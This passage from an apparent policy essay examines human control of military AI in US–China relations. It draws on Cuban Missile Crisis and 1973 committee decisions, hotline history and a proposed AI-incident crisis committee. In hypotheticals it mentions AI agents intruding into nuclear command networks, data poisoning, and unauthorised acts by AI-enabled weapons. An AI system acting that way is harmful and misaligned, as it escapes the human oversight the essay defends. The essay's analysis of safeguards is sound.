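Biden and Xi made their pledge on nuclear weapons in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 (Saltini and Pan, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, 2024). It took a year of diplomacy to reach (CNAS, *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI*, 2026). By May 2026, no follow-up talks had taken place. CNAS urged the two governments to have experts work out what the pledge means in practice and to extend the talks to conventional weapons. Its examples were an AI system that launches a cyberattack on the wrong target and a collision between two countries' autonomous drone ships.

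Trump and Xi made a broader pledge when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. The public knows of it from the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said on CNBC on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed humans should be involved in military AI decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him using the administration's term for AI, "super intelligence" or SI. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, noted that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

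The pledge has no text, so its scope is uncertain. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first version would cover a patrol drone's decision to change course, but the second might exclude most of the incidents that could start a crisis by accident. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

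Bessent's account is still useful evidence that the two leaders discussed more than nuclear weapons, but it is weak evidence of a shared commitment because it comes from one official on one side. Without agreed wording, an American officer would have no text to quote to a Chinese counterpart during an incident, and neither government could easily show that the other had broken a commitment.

### Red lines around command networks

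Two months before the Shenzhen meeting, Sisson and Jiang, both participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, published more specific proposals. The Straits Times describes them in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command networks or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the term to justify different degrees of autonomy. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals by mid-September.

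These rules restrict what machines may do, so a person could still order an attack on a command network. In a May 2026 paper, Jiang went further and proposed that the two countries explore a commitment not to attack each other's AI systems within nuclear command at all, including by data poisoning (corrupting the data a system learns from or works with). Under rules that restrict only machines, an intruder in the command network would look to the victim like something a person authorised. A mistake or a rogue program would be a somewhat more plausible explanation if both governments had renounced such attacks.

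A red line of this kind also makes it easier for leaders to delay a decision. They can safely wait only if they expect to be able to send orders later. An attack on their communications threatens that ability even if every submarine survives, and so increases L. Keeping intruders out of command networks therefore protects the longer decision window as well as preventing a particularly alarming type of incident.

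The rule would be hard to follow because, as Jiang points out, nuclear command networks may be widely distributed and include civilian or dual-use equipment. A state cannot avoid a satellite link or data centre that it does not know is part of the network, but a rival that disclosed all its sites would be handing over a list of targets. The rule would also be hard to verify, because spies and attackers use many of the same methods to enter a network. CNAS cites China's poor compliance with a 2015 agreement on cybersecurity as a reason for vigilance, while Jiang writes that the two countries frequently accuse each other of cyberattacks.

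Jiang also suggests exploring a ban on nuclear weapons aboard unmanned vehicles, beginning with disputed areas such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea. Such a ban would be easier to define than meaningful human control, but outsiders might still be unable to tell what a submarine drone was carrying.

### Why a human in the loop may have no time

A system has a "human in the loop" if it can use force only after a person authorises it. Kimball calls this principle necessary but insufficient for nuclear weapons. On Blair's timeline, the president is in the loop but has seven minutes to decide, and could order a launch on a false warning without breaking the Biden–Xi pledge.

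The same problem arises in conventional targeting. At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, testified that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports her testimony that AI has cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. She doubted that a person supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene before it caused harm. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine: Operational Realities from Ukraine's Frontline*, an opinion article, similarly argues that human approval can become nominal once there are more targets than any operator can review.

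The shortage arises partly because forces can strike targets faster than people can check them. In the first weeks of the war with Iran, American forces struck an average of one target every four minutes. If a proper check of a target's history and surroundings took 40 minutes, checking every target would have required ten people working at all times, or 30 people across three eight-hour shifts. A military with fewer checkers would have to strike more slowly or approve some targets without a proper check, and a rule that required only human approval would allow either.

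Official policy leaves this choice open. In 2023 the Pentagon issued a directive on autonomous weapons that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but also an AI strategy aimed at faster "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. A required second source is also of little use unless someone is available to consult it, and Military Times reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found in May 2026 that programmes for preventing civilian harm had lost staff and that a senior committee overseeing them had stopped meeting.

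Sudden attacks put similar pressure on commanders. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law imagines a system that reports Chinese paratroopers heading for Taiwan and offers a commander several responses. With only minutes to choose, the commander could not verify the report or consult existing plans, and might simply approve what the system recommended. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machines this way unless governments clearly define which decisions must be left to humans.

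Defining those decisions would help, but the person making them also needs a guaranteed minimum of time. For targeting, a military could limit the number of recommendations to what its staff can check, and record how long each person spent before approving one. If most approvals took a few seconds, commanders would know that the review was nominal. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, asked policymakers at the hearing to consider a related question, whether anyone could audit a system's decisions afterwards. A retaliatory strike involves few decisions, so a timed hold would be simpler, provided the leader's advisers knew what they had to find out before it ended.

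## Crisis committees: who decides and how

Advisers usually look for that information together, in a crisis committee. Some committees only advise, gathering evidence and debating options while someone else chooses. Others make the decision themselves, and their members share responsibility for the result. Legal authority, the power to give an order that the armed forces must obey, is separate from both roles. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, so a committee cannot settle that question even if its members all agree.

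In practice, these roles can overlap. Advisers who control what the leader hears, or who act while the leader is asleep, may in effect make the leader's decision. American officials kept the roles fairly distinct in October 1962 but not in October 1973.

### Kennedy's Executive Committee

At 8.45 a.m. on 16 October 1962, McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told President Kennedy that spy-plane photographs showed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy asked his main advisers to meet at 11.45, according to the notes to a JFK Library transcript. Most of them leaned towards an air strike that day, and Kennedy said they would certainly take out the missiles. If they had been forced to choose that afternoon, they might well have bombed Cuba.

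Kennedy and his advisers had almost a week to decide because the Soviet government did not know that the Americans had found the missiles in Cuba. Kennedy kept his public engagements while his advisers met in secret, split into groups to write the cases for an air strike and for a naval blockade, and criticised each other's drafts. They also had time to find a weakness in the air strike plan. On 21 October, the general who would have commanded the strike told Kennedy that he could not promise to destroy every missile.

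JFK: The Last Speech's *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026) shows how the argument had changed by 20 October. One adviser opposed an ultimatum backed by the threat of an air attack as too risky. He thought the Soviets would remove their missiles only if they got something in return, such as the withdrawal of American missiles from Turkey and Italy. Kennedy offered a trade involving Turkey a week later. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara cited a new intelligence estimate that Soviet ships would not use force to break a blockade.

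Kennedy announced the blockade on television on 22 October. The same day, *National Security Action Memorandum 196* (Kennedy, 1962) formally established the group as an Executive Committee of the National Security Council, soon known as ExComm, which would meet every morning at ten. Kennedy named twelve members besides himself, including the treasury secretary and the attorney general, Kennedy's brother Robert. The memorandum made Kennedy the chairman and did not provide for votes, so he made the decisions with ExComm's advice.

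### The lost U-2

At ExComm's first formal meeting, on 23 October, McNamara presented a plan for responding if a Soviet-built anti-aircraft missile shot down a U-2 spy plane over Cuba. According to a transcript edited by the historians Zelikow and May, Strategic Air Command would report the loss within about 15 minutes, and some eight aircraft would then destroy the missile site within two hours of the shooting. Washington could announce the loss and the strike almost together.

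Kennedy agreed. He also allowed McNamara to order the strike, but only if Kennedy was unavailable and the U-2 had clearly not just malfunctioned. One participant warned that they were unlikely to identify the site that had fired, and someone added that this did not really matter.

On 27 October, a missile shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot. The plan failed at its first step because the plane was hours overdue before ExComm learned what had happened. Bundy asked whether the air force could attack a missile site that night, and McNamara replied that it was too late. The first part of the delay was therefore not deliberate, and ExComm's choice was whether to strike the next morning.

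*October 27, 1962* (Bundy and Blight, 1987) is an edited transcript of the discussion. Several advisers favoured attacking the site at dawn, and McNamara spoke of wanting "an excuse to go in tomorrow". According to History News Network's *October 27, 1962*, General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reminded Kennedy that he had already agreed to retaliate. Kennedy asked whether Cuba had claimed the shooting, then turned the discussion back to the missiles in Turkey.

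Waiting was plausibly a risk. The Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27* show that the Joint Chiefs heard at 7.40 that evening that Soviet missiles in Cuba were on their launchers, with reloads ready. In *Dobrynin’s Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (1962), Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, reported that Robert Kennedy had told him the military was demanding that the president answer fire with fire. Kennedy also said the government would have to do so.

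Kennedy slowed the pace in several small steps. The JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) shows that he put off a decision on night reconnaissance until he had a full report on the day's flights. According to the library's record of the nine o'clock meeting that evening, he made an attack on the missile sites depend on whether they fired again the next day, and he did not approve a draft message to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about the lost plane. The CIA's *Memorandum of Executive Committee of the NSC Meeting* (1962) records that the United States flew no reconnaissance missions on 28 October, although the secretary of state had recommended them. Khrushchev announced that day that he would withdraw the missiles.

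One adviser had argued that a Russian crew firing such a missile "is not any accident". The tapes do not always make clear who was speaking, and Bundy and Blight attribute the remark to a State Department official, while History News Network attributes it to the deputy defense secretary. The adviser was right that the crew had fired on purpose. But History News Network reports that, according to declassified Soviet sources, officers in Cuba had acted without permission from Moscow, and that Khrushchev was furious. A strike at dawn would have retaliated for a decision that the Soviet leadership had not made. A committee could similarly mistake an unauthorized attack by an AI-enabled weapon for a decision by the other side's leaders.

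Kennedy also used the opposite kind of plan during the confrontation over Cuba. According to a CIA record of another meeting, he sent low-flying aircraft over Soviet bomber and missile sites after deciding that the United States would not respond if it lost one. The Joint Chiefs had recommended an immediate total blockade if an aircraft was lost. Kennedy's decision gave officials time to think, whereas the first plan had committed them to a strike within two hours of the same type of event.

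### Good process or a good president?

The psychologist Irving Janis used ExComm as a model of how a committee should work. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), he wrote that groupthink occurs when members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop realistically examining alternatives. One of his main examples was the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961. Many of the same people handled the missile crisis much better eighteen months later, and Janis credited the way they worked. Kennedy encouraged them to question one another outside their own specialties, brought in outside experts, had subgroups develop rival plans, and stayed away from some meetings so that nobody would simply follow his lead.

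Sheldon Stern, a former historian at the Kennedy Library, instead credited Kennedy more than the committee, because the secret recordings showed him that the president often resisted advisers who wanted military action. The recordings are unusually good evidence. Welch and Blight, in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, note that nobody in the room knew about them except the president and possibly his brother, so the others were not performing for historians. Memoirs are less reliable. Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days* gives the impression that ExComm heard about the U-2 before it settled its reply to Khrushchev, but Bundy and Blight show that the reply came first.

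The argument over Turkey on 27 October supports Stern. Khrushchev had offered in private to remove his missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, and then publicly demanded that it also remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy said the exchange would look like "a very fair trade" to any rational person. Nearly all his advisers wanted to reject or ignore the demand. That evening, he sent his brother to offer Dobrynin the trade in secret, and told only some of ExComm's members about the offer, which became part of the deal that ended the crisis.

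The advisers were an obstacle in some ways, but they also helped. While Kennedy was out of the room, McNamara told his colleagues that a strike would probably lead to an invasion of Cuba, and that the Soviets might then attack the missiles in Turkey, which would force NATO to respond. Vice President Lyndon Johnson asked why they should not trade those missiles if they were willing to give them up. When Kennedy returned, Llewellyn Thompson, the committee's specialist on the Soviet Union, persuaded him to give their reply to the first letter a chance before they sent anything else. McNamara had also suggested delaying the air attack for several days, although he wanted to keep up the flights and return any fire.

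Kennedy had also been president during the Bay of Pigs, so his judgment alone cannot explain why 1962 went better. The change in method may have helped, or he may have learned to distrust confident advice. The two crises differed in too many other ways to separate these explanations. Most plausibly, the committee gave Kennedy good options and he had the restraint to use them.

Some analysts do not accept that ExComm avoided groupthink. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, lists the missile crisis among the cases that showed either the harm done by groupthink or ignorance of the danger. The institute warns in its manual, *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, that the risk is greatest when a group is small, insular, cohesive and short of time. Most crisis committees will have at least some of these features, however carefully a leader chooses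 their members.

### The alert of October 1973

On the evening of 24 October 1973, near the end of a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev proposed in a letter to President Nixon that their two countries send troops to enforce a ceasefire in Egypt. He warned that the Soviet Union might otherwise consider acting alone. Henry Kissinger, both secretary of state and national security adviser, gathered a small group in the White House Situation Room. It included the defense secretary, the head of the CIA, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and Nixon's chief of staff, Alexander Haig.

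The group put American forces around the world on DEFCON 3 before midnight, about two hours after the letter arrived. The DEFCON scale of readiness runs from 5, for peacetime, to 1, the highest alert. In the early hours, the group sent Brezhnev a firm reply in Nixon's name.

Nixon did not attend the meeting. He was in the middle of the Watergate scandal and had forced out the prosecutor investigating him four days earlier. The country also had no vice president, because Spiro Agnew had resigned and Congress had not yet confirmed his successor. By Kissinger's account, Haig did not want to wake the president. Nixon wrote in his memoirs that he had heard about the letter and told Haig that it required action, possibly even an alert. The next morning, he approved what the group had done.

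If Nixon's version is accurate, the group filled in the details of a general instruction. If not, an advisory committee made a decision that a nuclear rival would reasonably attribute to the president. The defense secretary could legally raise the alert, and nobody in the room could have ordered a nuclear strike. But an alert can still lead to a war in which the president must decide whether to order one.

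In the group's favour, it acted quickly and the Soviet Union sent no troops to enforce the ceasefire. However, Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the leadership's meetings during the war, later wrote that the alert surprised and puzzled Soviet leaders. Some wanted to mobilise forces in response, but Brezhnev preferred not to react. If Israelyan's memory is right, the crisis ended partly because the Soviet leadership did not respond to the alert. The group had also hoped to keep the alert from the public, but it was in the news by morning.

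### George's requirements for crisis management

The political scientist Alexander George studied cases like these to find out how governments can defend their interests without starting a war. He concluded that both sides have to limit their aims and the means they use, and then listed seven more practical requirements:

- Political leaders keep control of military moves, including alerts and small deployments.
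- They create pauses in the tempo of military action, so that both sides can exchange messages and reconsider.
- They coordinate military moves with diplomatic ones.
- They use only military moves that show resolve and suit their limited aims.
- They avoid moves that suggest a large attack is coming.
- They choose options that signal a wish to negotiate.
- They leave the opponent a way out that it can accept.

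Kennedy's decisions on 27 October meet most of these requirements. The 1973 alert showed resolve, but because it was worldwide, it risked suggesting a large attack. Political control was also doubtful, since the president may have been asleep.

Even an attentive leader cannot control everything their forces do. On the day Kennedy held back from retaliating for the U-2 shot down over Cuba, another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace near Alaska, and both sides sent up fighters. With AI-enabled systems, leaders would also have to control what the software may do by itself. A committee that postpones retaliation achieves little if a cyber-defence program keeps breaking into the rival's networks during the pause.

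Military officers have reasonable objections to these requirements, since forces that wait for approval can lose the advantage of surprise or lose ships. The Quincy Institute notes that both American and Chinese doctrine stress taking the initiative, and that each military tends to believe it can control escalation. George knew that crisis management and military logic often conflict, and did not think his list alone would resolve the conflict. The list is most useful before a leader approves a military plan, for identifying what the plan would make harder, such as a pause or a way out.

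### Minutes or hours

A missile warning first triggers an emergency conference, as the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 did. On Blair's timeline, convening and briefing take six minutes.

A committee cannot work fast enough to respond to a missile warning. A land-based missile would take 27 minutes to arrive, whereas Kennedy's advisers met three hours after he learned about the missiles in Cuba. A committee can help during a warning only by deciding things beforehand, such as which sensor readings the president will see.

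A committee can also make the opposite mistake and rush as if it were handling a missile warning. Brezhnev's letter was alarming, but the Americans had more than minutes to reply. After a drone collision or a cyber intrusion, an early task is to work out how long each possible response would remain available, because officials under stress may assume they have less time than they do.

### Washington, Beijing and Moscow today

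In Washington, the National Security Council advises the president under a 1947 law. Cabinet-level officials can meet without the president as the Principals Committee, their deputies have a separate committee, and the White House Situation Room is staffed around the clock. Presidents use this system as much or as little as they like. In March 2025, senior officials discussed an imminent strike on Yemen in a group on Signal, a commercial messaging app, to which they had accidentally added a journalist. That May, President Trump made Secretary of State Marco Rubio acting national security adviser as well. Kissinger held the same two jobs in 1973. Combining them can speed up decisions, but it removes one person who might have disagreed.

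China's crisis decision-making process is "only dimly understood", according to the Quincy Institute. Its manual draws on more than fifteen years of simulations and talks with Chinese scholars, former officials and retired officers, whose habits may differ from those of current leaders. According to the manual, Xi Jinping would make all the key decisions in a serious crisis, consulting senior party colleagues, advisers and military officers.

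In China, the head of the Central Foreign Affairs Office, which runs the Communist Party's main foreign-policy commission, would probably be the first senior civilian to handle the crisis and would probably decide whether to inform Xi. China also has a National Security Commission, but it deals mainly with domestic security and the survival of the regime. A report of a military incident would travel from the frontline unit to a regional command, then to a defence ministry office that handles relations with foreign militaries, and then to the foreign-policy commission.

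One Chinese source told the manual's author that Xi would probably become involved only if there were deaths or gunfire. If so, he might not be involved at first if an AI agent entered a command network without damaging anything, although such an intrusion could be more dangerous than a fatal collision at sea.

Simulations suggest that Chinese leaders begin by asking who is to blame, whether the event could be an accident, how close it was to Chinese territory, and whether it coincided with an important political date or another country's actions. They do not answer the other side until they have agreed on the cause, their approach and the outcome they want. This takes time even when everyone works efficiently, and separate civilian and military reporting lines can add to the delay. American officials tend to interpret the silence as hostility.

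The information that reaches the top may also be poor. The Quincy Institute describes subordinates who delay bad news for fear of punishment and purges that leave fewer people willing to challenge Xi. The military can influence civilian leaders by delivering its own intelligence first, along with plans it has already prepared. But the system may have become faster, since senior leaders can now reportedly watch live video from the site of an incident, and some urgent intelligence can bypass the usual channels.

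Slow replies may also be tactical. Research in *China's Military Decision-making in Times of Crisis and Conflict* (Kamphausen, 2023) suggests that Beijing sometimes sees a crisis as a chance to change the situation in its favour, and so may be in less of a hurry to calm it. The volume also describes how Xi has strengthened his personal control of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. An outsider waiting for an answer could not easily tell whether Chinese leaders were still deliberating, had not heard the news or wanted the pressure to continue.

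Russia's Security Council brings together the main civilian, military and intelligence chiefs under President Vladimir Putin. Russian television broadcast a council meeting on 21 February 2022, three days before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Putin asked officials one by one whether Russia should recognise two breakaway regions of Ukraine as independent, and corrected the head of foreign intelligence when he stumbled over his answer. The meeting was more a public show of loyalty than a way for Putin to get advice. The defence minister and the chief of the general staff reportedly have nuclear briefcases, as the president does, but outsiders do not know whether either could block a launch order.

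### A committee for AI incidents

These cases suggest six additions to an ordinary crisis committee.

| Element | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Duty technical team | Preserve the AI system's logs, check for known faults and tell the committee what further evidence could arrive, and when |
| Official who argues for error | Make the best case that a fault, a misreading or an unauthorised act explains the incident, and say how to test it |
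| Separate reports | Give the committee the raw data first and the AI system's interpretation afterwards |
| Authority to hold | Let a named official suspend certain steps for a fixed time without waiting for the leader |
| Deputies | Provide each member with a substitute who has the same clearance and briefings |
| Rehearsals | Practise with realistic faults, including a wrong AI report and an absent leader |

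The technical team would explain the software to the committee, as Thompson explained Soviet politics in 1962. Its members must know which version is in use and how the military has configured it. They also need to be cleared to see classified logs before an incident, because clearance can take weeks. The Quincy Institute proposes a standing group of trained crisis managers who would advise senior officials before and during a confrontation with China. That group would understand Beijing better than the engineers would, but it could not tell a software fault from sabotage, so the committee would need both groups.

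#### Groupthink

A larger committee does not help much if everyone relies on the same evidence. Suppose five advisers each have a 70% chance of judging correctly whether an incident was an accident. If their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If all five repeat an AI report that is right 70% of the time, the majority will also be right 70% of the time.

Agreement between agencies can be misleading for the same reason. Erskine and Miller point out that the 18 US intelligence organisations may each develop their own AI systems and give the president competing assessments. Disagreement would at least warn the committee of uncertainty. If several agencies agree, the committee should ask whether they used the same model or the same data before it counts them as separate sources. This is easier to check if one briefer presents the raw readings and another presents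 the AI's interpretation.

Engineers can also fall into groupthink, especially if an incident threatens a product they built. The technical team should therefore include someone from outside both the programme and the company that supplied the software.

An official whose job is to argue that an incident was an error can become a formality. During the Vietnam War, President Johnson let George Ball, a senior diplomat, argue against escalation, but Ball's colleagues came to expect his dissent and could feel that by hearing it they had considered the other side. Research by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth found that people think more creatively when a dissenter sincerely disagrees than when someone plays devil's advocate.

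The role is more useful if the official can require a specific check. On 27 October 1962, such an official might have asked what evidence showed that Moscow had ordered the missile crew to fire. The committee probably could not have found out that night, but it would have known that its case for retaliation rested on an assumption. If the evidence still points to a deliberate attack after the check, the official should say so.

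#### Leaks

Kennedy's advisers could work in secret for almost a week because few people outside the government knew about the missiles. A modern committee should plan on having much less time. In 2022, an incorrect first report of the explosion in Przewodów spread around the world within hours.

Including deputies and engineers increases the number of people who might leak. The committee can limit this risk by giving the technical team the data about the system but not the military options. It also needs secure equipment that members can use wherever they are. Without it, busy officials may use their own phones, as officials did before the strike on Yemen.

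Secrecy also has drawbacks. Kennedy told only a small circle about the offer on Turkey. This protected the offer, which might have collapsed if his allies or opponents had heard about it, but the ExComm members he left out could not test the plan. It is better to share the evidence about an incident fairly widely within the committee and keep the negotiating position to a few people.

#### Delay

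Deputies would save the most time at the start of a crisis. Suppose a committee has six members, each with an 80% chance of joining a secure call within half an hour. The chance that all six join in time is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If each member has a deputy who is equally easy to reach, the chance that at least one of the two joins is 96%, and the chance that all six posts are represented rises to about 78%. The gain would be smaller if the same network failure cut off both members and deputies. Deputies also let members sleep during a crisis that lasts for days, and a deputy who arrives fresh may question an assumption that the others have stopped noticing.

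The other elements take time. Separate briefings might add ten or twenty minutes, and the official who argues that an error occurred could always ask for another test. The chair should therefore judge each check by the same criteria as the decision to wait at all, and allow it only if it could change the decision and will produce a result while the relevant response is still possible.

#### The leader's sole authority

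The authority to hold should let officials slow a crisis without the leader's approval, but not speed it up. The plan of 23 October did the reverse by letting McNamara order a strike if he could not reach Kennedy. In 1973, officials raised the alert in Nixon's absence. Under the proposed rule, a named deputy could stop automated counter-intrusions or postpone a retaliatory strike for a few hours. Ships and bases would keep the right to defend themselves. Raising the worldwide alert or attacking the rival's territory would require the leader's approval.

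This rule has a drawback if the rival has really attacked and the leader is missing or dead. The hold would therefore need an end time, after which authority would pass to a lawful successor, as in other emergencies. A rival might also try to cut off the leader's communications to trigger the hold, so evidence of such an attack should bring in the successor sooner.

An American president could order a nuclear launch despite a hold, overrule the committee on anything else, or never convene it. Requiring the committee's consent for a launch would take a change in the law, and critics would argue that the change weakened deterrence or left too little time during an attack. Without it, the committee's influence depends on what the president sees and whom the president trusts. In Beijing, a technical team might correctly conclude that a Chinese system had failed and still hesitate to tell Xi.

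Rehearsals give leaders their best chance to practise questioning AI assessments before a crisis, but leaders often let others take their place. In a 1982 American nuclear exercise, former secretary of state William Rogers played the president while Ronald Reagan watched part of it. A stand-in can test the telephones and the briefings, but the leader then gets no experience of hearing an AI assessment presented with high confidence, asking for the raw data and waiting for the answer.

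## Communication channels between rival capitals

A crisis committee can examine its own country's logs and sensor readings, but it may need the rival government to explain what a Russian or Chinese system was doing. An incident channel gives officials on both sides an agreed way to request that explanation.

Governments can use a channel to notify each other of something that has happened or soon will, such as a missile test. They can also ask about an event they do not understand, warn of what they will do if it continues, or bargain over how to end it. A duty officer can send a notification or a question at any hour, but warnings and bargains need someone who can speak for the leader. A private meeting worked well for bargaining when Robert Kennedy offered Dobrynin a trade over the missiles in Turkey. If a navy lost control of an armed drone near a rival's ships, the rival would need to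 know within minutes, and a short written message from a duty officer would be enough.

### American and Soviet arrangements

Khrushchev's private letter of 26 October 1962, in which he offered to remove his missiles from Cuba, took nearly twelve hours to reach Washington in full. The following June, the two governments signed a memorandum that created a direct link for emergencies. Each promised to keep the link working continuously and to deliver any message promptly to its head of government.

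The hotline between Washington and Moscow used two teleprinter circuits and had no telephone. The main circuit ran by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a radio circuit through Tangier was the reserve. American operators typed in English and Soviet operators in Russian. The embassies delivered the tapes used to encrypt the messages. Writing took longer than talking, but it gave translators an exact text and leaders time to think.

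Its first major use came on 5 June 1967, when the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, contacted President Johnson about the war that had just begun between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, and McNamara later recalled that nobody had properly extended it to the White House. The two leaders exchanged about twenty messages in six days. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, on 8 June, Johnson told Kosygin that American aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was entering the war. Two days later, Kosygin used the link to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

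The hotline memorandum did not specify when anyone had to use it. An agreement of September 1971 on nuclear accidents did. Each government promised to notify the other immediately in these cases, if they could create a risk of nuclear war:

- an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon
- the detection of unidentified objects by missile warning systems
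- signs of interference with those systems or their communications.

Each side also had to announce planned missile launches that would leave its territory in the other's direction. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, either side could request information, and both had to act in ways that reduced the chance of misinterpretation.

The clause on interference would cover an AI agent that broke into an early-warning network, although it was written decades before such software existed. The duty to report falls on the country that notices the interference, which may not be the country that owns the agent. The agreement also leaves a gap for false alarms. In November 1979, a test scenario caused NORAD's screens to show missiles, so there was no unidentified object to report, and Washington does not seem to have told Moscow. Brezhnev complained to President Carter after the news became public.

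The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 set rules for more ordinary encounters between the American and Soviet navies. Ships had to stay well clear of each other, avoid manoeuvres that would endanger a ship they were watching, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes. Pilots had to approach ships with caution and could not perform aerobatics over them. The navies reported collisions and other incidents through their attachés and met every year to discuss them. The agreement set no minimum distance, so crews had to judge how close was safe, and the two sides could disagree.

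American and Soviet naval officers credited the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement with reducing dangerous encounters, but it had limits. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed. The agreement covers the high seas, and the two governments disagreed about whether the American ships had a right to pass through those waters.

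In September 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital. The centres work around the clock and exchange written notifications, which at first covered missile launches and activities at sea that could endanger ships and aircraft. Either government can also send other messages as a gesture of goodwill. In 2013, Washington and Moscow agreed to use the same link for worrying cyber incidents, and the Obama administration reportedly used it in October 2016 to warn Russia about interference in the American election.

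The most ambitious plan would have put American and Russian officers in one room. In June 2000, Clinton and Putin agreed to build a centre in Moscow where the two countries would share data from their warning systems, including the time, place and direction of each launch and the missile's likely landing point. A Russian officer who doubted a warning could have checked it against an independent source by asking an American colleague what American satellites had detected. Officers had already tried the idea in Colorado, where they sat together over the New Year in case the millennium computer bug caused false alarms. The Moscow centre never opened. The two sides argued for years over taxes and legal liability, and then relations worsened.

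Governments rarely publish what passes over these links, so the best evidence of whether they still work is an occasional public use.

| Arrangement | Main duty | Latest public sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 hotline | Deliver messages promptly to the head of government | In November 2024 the Kremlin said that a secure line existed but was not in use |
| 1971 accidents agreement | Notify immediately of certain nuclear incidents | It has no end date, and neither side has announced a withdrawal |
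| 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement | Keep clear, do not simulate attacks, report incidents | It renews every three years, and neither side has announced a withdrawal |
| 1987 risk reduction centres | Exchange notifications around the clock | Russia sent a launch notification in November 2024 |
| 2000 joint data centre | Share early-warning data | It never opened |

Russia's notification to the United States in 2024 is the most encouraging case, because the nuclear risk reduction channel worked during a war, when the two countries' presidents were not speaking. Russia was about to fire a new intermediate-range missile, which could have carried a nuclear warhead, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Pentagon confirmed that it had received brief advance notice through the channel, and the Kremlin said the notice came 30 minutes before launch.

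New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, as Kang notes in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. This removed much of the centres' work. The duty to announce long-range missile tests does not depend on New START, because it comes from a separate 1988 agreement.

### The record between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have had a direct line between their presidents since 1998. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, Clinton tried to telephone Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not take a call for about a week.

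On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American aircraft landed on the island without permission. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials, who did not answer or return his calls. China held the 24 crew members for eleven days.

In 2008 the Pentagon and the Chinese defence ministry agreed to set up a telephone link, and in 2015 they added a procedure for using it in a crisis. Calls usually have to be arranged in advance. Kurt Campbell, then President Biden's chief adviser on Asia, complained in 2021 that the few times Americans had used a hotline to China, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

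China cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. On 4 February 2023, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart that day. China's defense ministry refused, and said a few days later that the Americans had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation. Regular military contacts resumed only after Presidents Biden and Xi met that November.

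Carla Freeman, an American specialist on China, attributes this record to the way Chinese institutions work. An officer who answers the telephone has no authority to discuss an incident until the leadership has settled its position, so silence in the first hours may mean only that it has not yet done so.

Other analysts believe Beijing withholds contact as leverage. On this view, Chinese leaders treat a call as something the United States must earn, and see an advantage in leaving American commanders unsure what will happen if they keep patrolling near China. Chinese officials have reportedly compared crisis lines to seat belts that would encourage a dangerous driver to speed.

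The evidence supports both explanations, for different events. The unanswered calls of April 2001 look like an institutional failure, because they came in the first hours after an accident. The refusal of 2023 looks more like leverage, because the ministry replied and gave a political reason for saying no, and the wider break in military contact lasted for months. A duty officer with permission to confirm receipt of a message would help if the problem is a lack of authority, but procedural changes will not help much if Chinese leaders have decided to stay silent.

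American habits can also hinder communication. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Pete Hegseth became the first defense secretary to accompany a president there. According to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, he and the Chinese defense minister, Dong Jun, do not appear to have met separately, probably because Washington has long avoided treating the Chinese minister as the defense secretary's equal. China's account of the leaders' talks included a call for both sides to make better use of their communication channels, including military ones.

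### Why keep a line that may not be answered

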